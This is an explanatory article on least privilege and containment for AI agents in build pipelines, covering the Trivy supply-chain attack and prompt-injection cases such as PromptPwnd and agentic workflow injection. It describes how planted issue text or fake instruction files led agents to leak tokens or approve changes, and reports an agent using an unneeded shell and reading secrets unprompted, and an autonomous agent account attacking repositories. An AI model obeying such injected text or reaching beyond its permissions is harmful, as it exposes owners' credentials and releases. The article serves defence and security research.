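# Containment and least privilege for AI agents in build pipelines and security tools

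## Build pipelines, AI agents and the principle of least privilege

A build pipeline is a series of automated steps that build, test, scan and release software. Programmers also call it CI/CD, short for continuous integration (merging each change into the shared code soon after writing it) and continuous delivery (automating most of the work of getting changes to users). Many software teams now run AI agents in their pipelines to review changes, sort bug reports and look for security flaws. These agents often read text written by strangers, and the machines they run on may hold credentials for changing or publishing the software. Engineers use containment and least privilege to try to limit the damage a misled agent can do. Containment means isolating the agent's process from the rest of the machine and the network, and least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions its current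 task needs.

Much of what researchers know about agents in this position comes from GitHub Actions, the pipeline service of the code-hosting site GitHub.

### One code change on its way to release

Suppose a programmer at a company edits a function and proposes the edit as a pull request, a change that colleagues can inspect before it enters the main code. Opening the pull request is an event, and GitHub checks whether any workflow in the repository lists that event as a trigger. GitHub defines a workflow as a file in the repository that sets out one or more jobs. Each job consists of steps that run in order. A step runs either a shell script or an action, which is packaged automation that someone outside the company may have written.

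Each job runs on a machine called a runner. GitHub supplies a new virtual machine for each job, except with its smallest runner type, which has a single CPU and is a container on a shared machine. Companies can also provide their own runners, but they are then responsible for making sure that nothing from one job carries over to the next.

Before the job starts, GitHub creates a job token (GITHUB_TOKEN in workflow files), a temporary credential that lets the steps act only on the repository containing the workflow. The token expires when the job ends, and on a hosted runner it lasts six hours at most. The token could once write to the repository by default. GitHub (2023) judged this too permissive and made read-only tokens the default for new enterprises, new independent organisations and new personal repositories, but did not change existing ones. A new repository in an old organisation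 inherits the organisation's setting, so its jobs may still get tokens that can write. The owner can override the default by listing permissions in the workflow file, a feature GitHub (2021) introduced to support least privilege. Any permission missing from the list is set to "none".

The owner supplies other credentials, such as a cloud key or a token for publishing packages, which are stored as secrets. The workflow file names the secrets that a job uses.

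When a colleague has approved the pull request and the required checks have passed, the change merges into the main branch. The merge can trigger a second workflow that builds the final version and publishes it. This release job usually holds the most valuable credentials in the pipeline. Careful teams make it wait for a person's approval, and GitHub lets owners withhold certain secrets from a job until a reviewer approves. Some teams avoid storing a cloud key by giving their workflow permission to request a short-lived login token for the cloud provider. GitHub notes that this permission doesn't let the workflow change the repository, but the workflow still gets whatever access the cloud account grants it, which may be extensive.

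### Why one step can reach what another step holds

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), an account of the company's security design for agents, explains that everything in a workflow run on the virtual machine shares one trust domain by default, with no barrier between steps. It describes this as a feature for fixed scripts, which can pass files and tools to each other freely.

The steps of a job share a disk, so a test step can use the program that the build step left there, but a malicious step can also alter a file that a later step will run. On the Linux and macOS machines, any step can also take administrator rights without a password, according to GitHub's *Supported runners and hardware resources*. GitHub's *Compromised runners* explains that an attacker who can run commands can collect credentials by printing the environment variables, or by reading the script file on disk into which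 the runner has written a secret's value. The runner clears from memory any secret that the workflow never mentions, but a determined attacker can still reach the job token and the secrets that the workflow does use, even if only one step was supposed to need them.

Log filtering and short-lived tokens protect less than they seem to. GitHub blanks out secrets that appear in a job's log, but a command can get around the filter by printing a secret in two pieces. A token's short life helps only if an attacker is slow to use it, and a waiting server can use a stolen token within a fraction of a second. Splitting a workflow into separate jobs gives more protection, because each job then has its own machine and token.

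### Changes that come from outsiders

The programmer in the example already had permission to write to the repository. RunsOn, a company that sells runners, explains that this is why a pull request from a branch of the same repository normally gets the usual secrets and token.

Open-source projects also receive pull requests from forks, which are changes that outsiders propose from their own copies of the repository. With the ordinary trigger, pull_request, GitHub runs the workflow file that results from merging the outsider's change, so the outsider can rewrite the workflow. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* gives this as the reason for the restrictions on such runs: the job token is read-only, the job receives no other secrets, and a maintainer may have to approve the run before it starts. In private repositories, however, an administrator can choose to send secrets and tokens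 with write access to workflows from forks.

These restrictions prevent some useful automation, since a workflow with a read-only token cannot label an outsider's pull request or comment on it. GitHub therefore offers a second trigger, pull_request_target, which responds to the same events but takes the workflow file from the repository's own default branch. By default, it also fetches the code from there. Since the outsider controls neither the workflow file nor that code, GitHub lets the job have secrets and a token with write access. GitHub scheduled the trigger to be blocked by default in public repositories from 2 December 2026.

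The arrangement is safe unless the workflow fetches the outsider's code and then runs it. Workflow authors often do this to test the change with access to, say, a private package registry. A single command such as "make test" can then run the outsider's commands in the same environment as the repository's credentials, because it follows a build file that the outsider wrote. Workflows that start on a new comment are open to the same mistake. For all of these workflows, GitHub advises inspecting the outsider's code only as data and never executing it.

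### Agents in place of fixed scripts

A pipeline agent is a language model with access to tools. A workflow starts the agent, which then chooses its own steps. The model only produces text. Ordinary software called the harness loads the instructions, sends them to the model with the material to work on, and reads the reply. If the reply contains a tool call, such as a shell command or a code search, the harness runs it and returns the result to the model. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer.

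Labelling shows how an agent differs from a fixed script. A script might attach "needs triage" to every new issue (a bug report or request), whatever the issue contains. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow in the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that leaves the choice to a model. The workflow copies the issue's title and body into a prompt, the agent picks the labels, and a later job applies them. Whoever writes the issue therefore has some influence over what the workflow does. A wrong label does little harm, but the same design is much riskier when the agent has a shell and a token with write access.

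Such agents are already widely used. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub code search in September 2026 returned about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Claude Code Action, Anthropic's ready-made component for running its agent in a workflow. OpenAI's Codex Action appeared in about 2,200 and Google's Gemini CLI Action in about 1,600. These counts are a rough guide to how many agents run, because some of the files may be dormant or may start the agent only when a maintainer asks. Not every "AI" component contains an agent. Of 1,033 reusable actions that Wang and colleagues collected as AI-assisted, 160 could act through tools, 572 used a language model in a more limited way, typically to return text, and 301 used no language model.

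An agent that reads text from outsiders is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone plants text for the agent to treat as instructions. For example, an outsider writes in a pull request's description that the reviewer must first run a certain command and paste its output, which contains the job token, into a comment.

This weakens the old advice about outsiders' code. Handling a file as data protects a fixed script, because a script that only reads a file does not follow instructions in it. A model may follow them, and an agent has to read the file to do its job. Agents also push teams towards the riskier trigger, because an agent needs its model provider's key, which is stored as a secret, and a pull request from a fork normally gets no secrets. Isbarov and colleagues had to change the workflow for Google's agent from pull_request to pull_request_target to give it its secrets on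 pull requests from forks.

### Least privilege, ambient authority and the confused deputy

The principle of least privilege is much older than language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes it among its design principles for protecting stored information. Every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", in the wording reproduced on the course page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*. In a pipeline, a job that only runs tests should get a token that can read the code and do nothing else.

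Pipelines that break the principle of least privilege usually do so through ambient authority, the permissions a program has because of where it runs, whether or not its task needs them. For instance, a spelling checker that runs as a step of the release job can reach the publishing token, although it needs only the text files. Sometimes the authority is hard to notice. Isbarov and colleagues found that the standard action for fetching code had written the job token, in an easily reversed encoding, into a settings file inside the fetched copy. An agent that could read its working directory could therefore read the token.

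*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an agent as a model, a set of tools, an environment and a set of privileges. It argues that the danger comes from privileges that exceed what the task needs and that the agent can use through its tools. In a small experiment, Goel gave an agent based on GPT-5.1 five tools, including a shell, and ran each scenario ten times without protections. When the task required only reading and writing files, the agent still used the shell in 40% of runs. When the environment variables contained secrets, it accessed them in every run. Ten runs per scenario with one simple agent cannot establish how often this would happen in real pipelines. The shell result is still relevant to least privilege, because the agent used a tool it did not need without an attacker prompting it.

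A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a lightly altered true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold shared computer time. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Each part worked as intended, but the operating system checked only whether the compiler could write there, not whose authority it was using for that write, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

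In a build pipeline, the same problem arises when an outsider who cannot push code to a repository writes a comment that leads an agent with a write-access token to push it. Hardy's compiler received the file name through a separate input that a programmer could have checked. An agent receives its owner's instructions and the outsider's text as one stream of language, so the confusion is harder to prevent in the model. Removing authority that the task does not need limits what the outsider can do even when the model is fooled.

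### An example scanner

The authority a task needs is easiest to judge in a concrete case. One example is an AI scanner (a pipeline agent whose task is to find, report or fix security flaws) in a company's private repository. The scanner starts on every pull request. It reads the code, and when it suspects a flaw, it builds and runs the program to confirm it. It also looks up advisories, which are public notices of known flaws in software libraries. It then comments on the pull request, proposes a fix where it can, and reports a pass or a fail. The repository's rules forbid merging a change that fails.

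| Task | What the scanner needs | What a default setup may also give it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the private code | Read access to one repository | Write access to the code and releases |
| Build code to confirm a flaw | Compilers, libraries and a disposable machine | Administrator rights on the runner and secrets that other steps use |
| Look up advisories | Connections to a few advisory databases | Connections to almost any host on the internet |
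| Comment on the pull request | A way to post a comment there | Write access to issues, packages and deployments |
| Propose a fix | A way to submit a patch for review | The power to push directly to unprotected branches |
| Report pass or fail | One result for the change under review | The power to post results for other checks |
| Consult its model | A connection to the model provider that carries a valid key | A readable copy of the key itself |

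The right-hand column describes an older repository with permissive settings, where the team has added the scanner as a step in an existing job. A new repository with a read-only token would give the scanner less access, but the open network and administrator rights would remain. The listed needs don't include a publishing token or a cloud key, so the scanner would get them only by sharing a job with steps that use them. Sharing a job in this way is a greater concern now that attackers have compromised Trivy, a widely used open-source scanner.

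To propose a fix in the usual way, the scanner must create a branch, and the permission to create one also allows other changes to the repository's contents. Cutting the list of permissions cannot fully solve this problem, because the platform has no permission narrow enough for the task. The scanner could instead output its patch as a file, and a separate step could open the pull request.

Confirming a flaw is harder to do safely, because the scanner has to execute the code under review. A hostile build script could then search the scanner's machine for credentials without having to fool the model. A private repository restricts who can open a pull request, but the scanner still reads advisories from the internet and builds libraries that people outside the company wrote. Even with every credential removed, the scanner could still pass a change that it should have failed, because its job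 requires the power to pass changes.

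## Why a trusted scanner is a valuable target

Security scanners are a good target for an attacker who wants publishing tokens and cloud keys. Thousands of organisations run the same few scanners, often in the jobs that build and release their software. An attacker who takes over one scanner can run code in the jobs that use it without first breaking into any of the organisations.

### What an attacker gains

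Aqua Security maintains Trivy, which checks source code, configuration files and container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run) for known flaws. Pipelines can call it through a ready-made action, trivy-action. Proulx reports in *20 Days Later* (2026) that more than 10,000 GitHub workflows refer to this action.

A scanner has to read many files to be useful. Trivy can search a repository for passwords that programmers left there by mistake, so it wouldn't look suspicious if it opened a file full of cloud keys. It also tends to run in jobs with access to valuable credentials. Many teams scan a container image just before publishing it, in the same job that logs in to their image registry. In *Trivy Compromised a Second Time*, Sharma (2026) examined jobs that had run a malicious copy of trivy-action and found that some had access to Amazon cloud credentials and image registry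 tokens.

Organisations often exempt well-known tools from checks they apply to other software. The Apache Software Foundation had allowed its open-source projects to use any action from a "verified creator", meaning a publisher whose identity GitHub has confirmed. It suspended that permission while it investigated the Trivy attack, according to its *Trivy Security Incident*. This confirmation does not help when someone else is using the publisher's credentials.

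The scanner's output is also valuable to attackers because it lists flaws the owner has not yet fixed. An AI scanner that confirms flaws by exploiting them may include a working attack in its report. The Trivy attackers seem to have had little interest in such lists, since their malware collected credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and command histories.

### The token theft in February

A workflow in Trivy's own pipeline, API Diff Check, had the classic `pull_request_target` flaw of running a set-up step from an outsider's code. BoostSecurity, which published *MegaGame10418*, had detected the weakness automatically on 29 November 2025, three months before the first known exploit.

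Shortly after midnight UTC on 27 February 2026, an account named MegaGame10418 opened a pull request against Trivy. It pushed malicious code 44 seconds later and closed the pull request 17 seconds after that. The code altered a set-up step so that it downloaded a script that read the memory of the runner's main process, picked out the values marked as secret and sent them to a public web service. The service logged its last request about nine minutes after the push, which BoostSecurity thinks is most likely when the attacker received the token.

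The token was a personal access token for aqua-bot, the account that automated Aqua's releases. Unlike a job token, it remained valid after the job ended and worked in Aqua's other repositories. Proulx found it in at least 33 workflows across the organisation. The job compared two versions of some code and did not need such a credential, so giving it one was a clear case of ambient authority.

The damage became public on 28 February. Someone used the token to make the Trivy repository private, put an empty one in its place, and delete every release from version 0.27.0 to 0.69.1. They also published a suspicious version of Trivy's extension for the VS Code editor.

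### Whether an AI agent stole the token

Many reports blame the theft on hackerbot-claw, a GitHub account that described itself as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5". Sharma (2026) attributed the theft to the account within days in *hackerbot-claw*, and Palo Alto Networks' *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* repeats the attribution. The account certainly attacked Trivy. Its pull request started the vulnerable workflow at 03:28 UTC on 28 February, and the build log contains its download command. Nineteen minutes later, someone used the stolen token to push a boastful message to Trivy's front page under hackerbot-claw's name.

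But MegaGame10418's script had run more than a day earlier. The blogger Stéphane Robert gives a maintainer's timeline, based on audit logs, in which the token was already in use on 27 February. In *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, Rami McCarthy (ramimac, 2026), a researcher at the security company Wiz, calls it false that hackerbot-claw compromised Trivy. He quotes Aqua's post-mortem, which found hackerbot-claw's behaviour "different than the other events inspected".

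The first theft most likely came from the account MegaGame10418, using a short script built on a published technique, and there is no public evidence that a language model directed it. Another account, hackerbot-claw, also ran code in Trivy's pipeline. The two accounts may have had the same owner, as a Trivy maintainer initially believed from the audit logs. BoostSecurity reports that hackerbot-claw's operator used the AI agent OpenClaw to find and attack targets, but it is unclear how closely a person supervised the agent.

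According to Sophos, a member of TeamPCP, the criminal group behind the later attack on Trivy, told *Forbes* that the group had used an AI agent for social engineering against Aqua. The source is a criminal with an interest in building a reputation, and the claim does not settle who took the token in February.

### The moved tags and the malicious release

Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. The replacement took a few days, and Aqua's GitHub advisory, *GHSA-69FQ-XP46-6X23* (2026), says the attacker may have used a token that still worked to steal the new secrets during that period. On 20 March, Proulx still considered it an open question how the attacker had got back in. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) later concluded that the attacker had kept access through credentials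 that were still valid.

The attackers returned on 19 March and exploited how workflows refer to actions. Git, which stores the code's history, identifies each saved state of the code, or commit, by a hash, a long number computed from the commit's contents. A version tag such as 0.34.0 is only a label pointing to a commit, and anyone with enough access can point it at a different one. Most workflows refer to an action by its tag, so moving the tag changes the code they run without changing the workflow file.

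At about 17:43 UTC the attackers moved nearly all the tags of trivy-action and all seven tags of setup-trivy, the action that installs the scanner. For each trivy-action tag, they took the latest genuine code, replaced one script, and copied the author, date and message from the commit the tag had pointed to before. To anyone glancing at the history, the result would have looked like an old, ordinary release.

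Accounts differ on the number of tags affected. Proulx gives 75 of 76, citing the security company Socket, and 75 also appears in a passage that Aqua added to its update from outside research. Aqua's GitHub advisory, its timeline and the public vulnerability record, OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), all give 76 of 77. Aqua had access to the repository's audit log, so 76 of 77 is the better figure. All the accounts agree that only tag 0.35.0 was unaffected.

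The attackers also published a malicious version of Trivy itself. They tagged a commit that belonged to no branch of the project as v0.69.4, which started the release workflow. The commit made the workflow use a forged copy of GitHub's checkout action, which normally fetches the code to be built. The forged copy downloaded extra source files from aquasecurtiy.org, a domain with two letters swapped, and the workflow built them into Trivy and released the result through Aqua's usual channels. The malicious files never entered Trivy's main branch, so a reviewer of that branch would have found nothing wrong. Homebrew, a package manager that compiled Trivy from source, distributed a clean copy for the same reason.

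| Component | What the attackers did | Exposure (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| trivy-action | Moved 76 of 77 tags | 19 March 17:43 to 20 March 05:40, about 12 hours |
| setup-trivy | Moved all 7 tags | 19 March 17:43 to 21:44, about 4 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | Published a malicious release | 19 March 18:22 to 21:42, about 3 hours |
| Trivy images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | Published malicious images on Docker Hub | 22 March 15:43 to 23 March 01:40, about 10 hours |

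Aqua's timeline lists the attack as contained at 20:38 UTC on 19 March, but trivy-action delivered malware for another nine hours. The images published on 22 March involved a separately stolen Docker Hub credential. That day the attackers also made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

### What the malware took

The first half of the 204-line malicious script stole credentials, and the second half was the genuine Trivy script, so users still got their normal scan results. On GitHub's machines, the malware used passwordless administrator rights to search the runner's memory for secrets. On companies' own runners, it searched more than 50 file locations for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets.

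The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to the misspelled domain. If that failed and the workflow had supplied a personal access token, the malware created a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account and uploaded the stolen data there. Aqua Security notes that an ordinary job token could not do this.

Sharma, whose company StepSecurity sells pipeline monitoring, confirmed in a test that the malware could not extract secrets that a workflow never mentioned, even when the workflow had inherited all of its organisation's secrets. But Sharma also saw attackers use stolen credentials to add workflows to other repositories in order to extract the secrets stored there.

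### From Trivy to KICS and LiteLLM

Within days TeamPCP had compromised the GitHub action for KICS, another security scanner, made by Checkmarx. Dream Group's *TeamPCP* (2026) describes this as a consequence of the Trivy attack, while Aqua Security calls it a parallel compromise. The same group was responsible for both, but it is less certain that a credential stolen through Trivy gave the group access to KICS.

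The attackers used pipeline tokens stolen through Trivy to publish malicious LiteLLM packages, according to eSecurity Planet's *TeamPCP Compromised LiteLLM in AI Supply Chain Attack*. LiteLLM is a Python library that connects applications to more than 100 language model providers. Trend Micro found malicious code in two versions of the library. The code stole credentials, tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines that run containers), and installed a back door. Dream Group puts LiteLLM's downloads at more than 95 million a month and reports that the attackers also infected at least 66 JavaScript packages with a worm, a program that spreads by itself.

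Ramimac summarises two investigations into how the attackers used stolen cloud keys. Wiz found that they first tested the keys with TruffleHog, a legitimate tool for finding leaked secrets, and began exploring victims' cloud accounts within 24 hours. In a case Kudelski Security investigated, they examined 24 storage areas, which contained five unencrypted private keys. The stolen credentials allowed them to create new users, but they did not.

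In August 2026, Australian police charged two men over the campaign that began in March. In the transcript of the Australian Federal Police's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), police allege that the men belonged to a syndicate whose malicious code potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations. They also allege that over half a million credentials were stolen. Vicens reports in *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* that the men face 14 charges between them. An FBI official described one of them as TeamPCP's alleged leader. The officials declined to name the affected software and did not mention hackerbot-claw or the February theft.

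### A rough calculation of reach

The number of secrets exposed by a malicious scanner depends on how many pipelines run it before someone removes it, and on what those pipelines hold:

*secrets exposed = workflows using the tool × share that ran it in time × share of those with stored secrets × secrets in each*

Sharma provides figures for two of these factors. StepSecurity checked 767 popular public repositories that used the Trivy actions and found that 45 (about 6%) had run a malicious version. In 5 of those 45 (about 11%), the job gave the malware access to stored secrets. If these shares held for 10,000 workflows, about 590 would have run the malware and about 65 would have exposed stored secrets. If each exposed job held three secrets, which is purely an assumption, the attackers would have collected about 200 secrets. They would also have got a job token from every run, though most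 would have expired quickly.

This estimate is probably too low because the sample left out pipelines that ran the Trivy program without the action, as well as private repositories, where companies keep the pipelines that deploy their products. If half of the 590 workflows had exposed ten secrets each, the total would be about 2,950. Nobody outside the affected companies knows the right inputs, so the calculation is useful mainly for showing which factors matter. Faster removal lowers the share of workflows that expose secrets, and keeping scanners out of jobs that hold secrets lowers the number of secrets each workflow exposes.

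Even the higher estimate is less than 1% of the half million credentials in the police allegation. The police figure covers the whole campaign, including victims compromised through other software, and some machines may have held hundreds of credentials each. The formula also gives every secret equal weight, although a single token that could publish LiteLLM was worth more to the attackers than hundreds of expired job tokens.

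### Replaced code and steered decisions

In the Trivy attack, criminals replaced the scanner's code. An attacker can also leave the code intact and give the scanner input that causes it to miss a flaw or take a harmful action. A conventional scanner follows fixed rules, which limits this second kind of attack, but an AI scanner is open to prompt injection as well as code replacement.

hackerbot-claw tried steering in the same week that it attacked Trivy. In another project's repository it rewrote the file of instructions that an AI code reviewer loads, hoping to make the reviewer approve its change. The reviewer recognised the attempt and refused, as Sharma reports. The tampered Trivy extension for VS Code combined both methods. According to Robert, its altered code carried prompts aimed at the AI assistants on developers' computers.

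Where a team should put its limits depends on whether an attacker might steer the agent or replace its harness. A steered agent can act only through the tools its harness offers, so a harness that blocks shell commands gives real protection. An attacker who replaces the harness removes that block with it. The token's permissions, the machine boundary and a network filter outside the job apply in both cases, which is a strong reason to enforce the most important limits where the scanner cannot change them.

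### Pinning, locking and signing

The main defence against replaced code is pinning, which means naming the exact commit to run by its full hash. Changed code has a different hash, so moving a tag has no effect on a pinned workflow. The need for pinning was well known before the Trivy attack. In March 2025, attackers moved the tags of tj-actions/changed-files, a popular action that lists the files altered by a code change, to a commit that copied secrets from the runner's memory into the build log. Proulx points out that the Trivy attack came almost exactly a year later.

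Dependency locking applies the same idea to software packages. A lock file records the exact version of every package a project uses, including those that other packages depend on, and usually a hash of each one. The installer stops if a download doesn't match its recorded hash. A project locked to an older version of LiteLLM would not have installed a malicious one until somebody updated the lock file.

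Aqua Security calls pinning to a full hash the only reliable protection. It did protect most of those who used it, but the Trivy attack exposed several weaknesses:

- **A pinned action can fetch unpinned code.** Until April 2025, trivy-action itself referred to setup-trivy by a movable tag. The GitHub advisory warns that teams who had pinned an older commit got a safe trivy-action, which then fetched the malicious setup-trivy. Teams that told the action to install the latest version of Trivy could also receive the malicious release.
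- **A hash can identify a forged commit.** GitHub stores the commits of a repository and its forks together, so an outsider's commit can appear under the official repository's address. The attackers used this to insert their forged checkout action into Trivy's release workflow. They pinned it by its full hash, which made the change look like good security practice.
- **Somebody has to update the pin.** The open-source project k8gb uses Renovate, a bot that proposes updates. During the attack, Renovate opened a pull request that changed k8gb's pin for trivy-action to a malicious commit, and the workflow then ran it, as Sharma found.

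A team can deal with the first weakness by checking what its pinned actions download, although this takes work and what they download may change with each update. For the second, it can check that the commit belongs to a branch of the official repository. GitHub shows a warning when the commit doesn't.

Waiting before accepting updates would help with the third, since the malicious versions of Trivy were available for 12 hours at most. Aqua's commercial product lags behind the open-source version and adds its code only after a review, and Aqua has found no sign that the malicious release reached that product. The delay has to start when the team first sees the new commit, because the attackers gave their commits old dates, and a tool that relied on those dates would have treated the malware as years-old code. Waiting is also risky when the update fixes a flaw that criminals are already exploiting.

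GitHub also offers immutable releases, which cannot be changed after publication. According to the GitHub advisory, this feature protected trivy-action 0.35.0 because Aqua had turned it on shortly before publishing that version. Aqua's later update includes a different explanation from outside researchers, who said that tag 0.35.0 already pointed to the commit on which the attackers based their forgeries, so the attackers could not easily disguise a change to it. The update also reports that GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge beside the malicious tags, possibly because the attackers had published them as immutable releases after moving them. The badge shows only that a release can no longer change, so a release that was already malicious when it was locked can also carry it.

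Digital signatures have a similar limit. Publishers sign releases so that users can check where they came from. Users of Trivy 0.69.2, for example, could confirm that Aqua's pipeline had signed it on 1 March, well before the malicious release. But a pipeline controlled by an attacker may sign the attacker's code. Proulx found that Trivy's release job wrote a private signing key to disk unencrypted, where the forged checkout action could have read it.

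In later attacks, TeamPCP gained control of other projects' release pipelines, which then issued genuine provenance attestations (signed records of how and where a pipeline built a file) for malicious packages. ramimac stresses that the group did not break the cryptography. The attestations correctly identified the pipeline that built the packages, but users had wrongly taken that as evidence that the packages were safe.

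A team using an AI scanner can pin the action, the harness and any plugins the harness loads. It usually cannot pin the model by hash, because the model runs on the provider's servers and the team has no copy to check. The issues, comments and code that the scanner reads also change from run to run, and an attacker can use them to misdirect the scanner even if its own code is exactly what its publisher released.

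## How a pipeline agent can be misdirected

An outsider can misdirect a pipeline agent by writing an issue, comment or pull request that the agent will read. The outsider doesn't need to change the workflow file or the agent's code, or steal a credential. Wang and colleagues call this flaw agentic workflow injection and describe two paths. The outsider's text can reach the agent's prompt and steer its tools, or the agent's output can reach a later script that acts on it without checking it properly.

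### Both paths in one issue labeller

The issue labeller in OpenAI's Codex repository contains both paths. An agent in one job picks the labels, and a second job attaches them. Anyone can start the labeller by opening an issue, because the owner set the list of allowed users to a wildcard.

Someone can open an issue whose body contains instructions to the agent instead of a bug report. If the agent follows them, it may use any tool the first job gives it. Wang and colleagues call this path prompt-to-agent. The possible damage depends on which tools and credentials that job has.

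The other path, prompt-to-script, works even if the model has no tools. The outsider only has to influence the model's reply, which the second job carries out using its own token. Splitting the work between two jobs keeps the token that can edit issues away from the agent, but the agent's reply still determines how the second job uses that token.

In this labeller, the worst result of the second path is a wrong label. Two other workflows that Wang and colleagues examined were more dangerous. Google published an example workflow in which a model received a batch of issues and returned issue numbers with labels for each. A script checked that the labels were valid, but not that the numbers came from the batch. Text in one issue could therefore make the workflow relabel a different issue or a pull request. This could matter in a repository where a maintainer's label allows another workflow to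 start. More than 100 other workflows had used Google's example or a close variant before Google corrected it.

GitHub's own template for summarising new issues had a worse flaw. The workflow pasted the model's summary into a shell command that posted it as a comment. A summary with the right punctuation could end the comment early and make the shell run the rest as commands. The attack needed only text from the model, because the shell step supplied the token. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but Wang and colleagues found 93 workflows that still used the old version.

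### How common the flaw is

Wang and colleagues collected 1,033 AI-assisted actions. Of these, 453 accepted a prompt from the workflow and 371 passed a model's output to later steps, but only 21 offered explicit control over who may invoke them. An action without this control is not necessarily vulnerable, because a workflow can check the user before calling it, but few workflows did.

The researchers then searched 13,392 workflows in 10,792 repositories with a program that performs taint analysis. Taint analysis marks data that an attacker could write as "tainted" and follows it to see whether it reaches a dangerous operation. The program reads workflow files without running them, and works as follows:

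1. It marks text that outsiders can write, such as issue titles, comments, branch names and commit messages.
2. It follows this text through variables, files and the outputs that one job passes to another.
3. If the text enters the prompt of an agent with tools, the program records a prompt-to-agent path.
4. If the text enters any model's prompt, the program marks the model's output as tainted too. It records a prompt-to-script path if that output reaches an operation that can change something.
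5. It discards paths that an outsider cannot start, for example because the workflow runs only for maintainers.

The fourth step deliberately overestimates the attacker's influence, because nobody can tell from a workflow file how a model will respond to a particular text. The program also ignores any instruction in the prompt to resist injection, because the instruction is only more text for the model to interpret and does not enforce anything.

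The program found tainted paths in 881 workflows. An effective check blocked outsiders in 362 of them, and the program reported the other 519 as flaws. Of the 362 protected workflows, 306 relied solely on a control built into the action, and only 56 had an effective check in the workflow itself. Safe defaults in a few popular actions therefore protect many owners who have added no check of their own.

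Wang and colleagues reviewed all 519 reports by hand and confirmed 496 as exploitable. Of these, 343 were previously unknown and 153 were already public but unfixed. The reviewers confirmed a flaw if they judged it exploitable by an outsider who can open issues, comment or submit pull requests, but cannot change the workflow, the repository's settings or its secrets. They also assumed that GitHub, the runner, the model provider and the maintainers' accounts are secure. They do not report attacking the 496 live workflows, and some attacks might fail because the model refuses, a secret is missing or the workflow no longer runs. *GitInject* measured how often attacks succeed when a real agent runs.

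The 496 cases are about 3.7% of the workflows searched, and most did not involve a steered agent. Prompt-to-script paths appeared in 419 cases and prompt-to-agent paths in 103; 26 cases had both. GitHub's ai-inference action, which typically just returns text, accounted for 393 cases. A team that uses a plain language model instead of an agent can still have the flaw if it lets the model's text control a script.

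The program also missed some flaws. The researchers sampled 400 alerts that four other tools had raised but the program had not, and 13 were real vulnerabilities. Fixing the flaws was slower than finding them. The team prioritised 187 of the unknown cases for disclosure, but 102 of the affected repositories had no private channel for reporting vulnerabilities. By the time of writing, the team had received 26 responses from maintainers, and 24 cases had been accepted or fixed.

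### Configuration-file injection

Some harnesses look for a file of standing instructions in the folder where they start. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, looks for one called GEMINI.md. An owner can use the file to explain once how to build the project or which folders the agent should leave alone. The harness loads the file in every session, along with the owner's other instructions.

This is convenient as long as the owner controls the folder. In a pipeline, the folder may hold an outsider's version of the code, including the instruction file. The harness then gives the outsider's instructions the same authority as the owner's, which is called configuration-file injection.

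In an ordinary prompt injection, the model receives outside text as material to work on and makes a mistake if it obeys that text. A configuration-file injection instead relies on a fault in the harness, which presents the attacker's text as the owner's, so even a model that obeyed only its owner would do what the attacker wanted. Training a model to resist injection therefore helps less against configuration-file injection, though a suspicious model may still refuse, as the AI reviewer that hackerbot-claw targeted did.

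The danger is greatest in a pull_request_target workflow that fetches the outsider's code, because the job can then hold both that code and secrets. An agent that reviews code has an obvious reason to fetch it. A harness can avoid the problem by taking its instructions only from the owner's branch. It should also load its settings files only from that branch, because an outsider who controls them may be able to loosen the limits on the agent's tools.

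Wang and colleagues count titles, comments and similar text as tainted sources, but not the files in a pull request, so their count probably leaves out most workflows that are vulnerable only to configuration-file injection.

### PromptPwnd: Google's issue triage

In *PromptPwnd* (December 2025), Daelman described an attack on the workflow that sorted new issues in Google's Gemini CLI repository. Daelman works for Aikido Security, which sells tools for finding such flaws.

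The entry point was the title and body of an issue, which the workflow inserted into the prompt. The workflow passed them through environment variables. This standard precaution stops a shell from running a stranger's text as commands, but it does not stop a model from treating the text as instructions.

The agent could use only four commands, one to print text and three to view, edit and comment on issues. But the job also exposed the key for the Gemini model, a Google Cloud access token, and a job token that could write to issues and pull requests. The agent did not need to read any of them to sort an issue.

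Daelman wrote an issue that began with an ordinary complaint and continued with text disguised as extra instructions from GEMINI.md. The agent then copied the model key and the job token into the body of the issue. On a public repository, anyone could have read them. Daelman ran the test on a private copy with test credentials, so it exposed none of Google's credentials. According to Daelman, Google fixed the flaw within four days of the report.

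Restricting the agent to the four commands, whose names sound harmless, did not prevent the theft, because the attacker could still choose what the edit command wrote.

Daelman also tested Anthropic's Claude Code Action, which by default runs only for users with write access to the repository. Daelman found that if an owner turns this check off, an attacker can almost always obtain a privileged job token, even when the workflow keeps the attacker's text out of the prompt and Claude fetches it with its own tools.

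That result casts doubt on Wang and colleagues' recommendation to give the agent only an issue's number and let it fetch the text through a restricted command. This separates the owner's instructions from the outsider's text more clearly, but the agent still reads the text. Checking who can start the agent probably matters more than how the text reaches it.

### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding assistant whose makers have announced five million installs. On 21 December 2025 they added an agent to answer new issues in its repository. *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), by the security researcher Adnan Khan, explains how a single issue could have let an attacker take control of Cline's releases.

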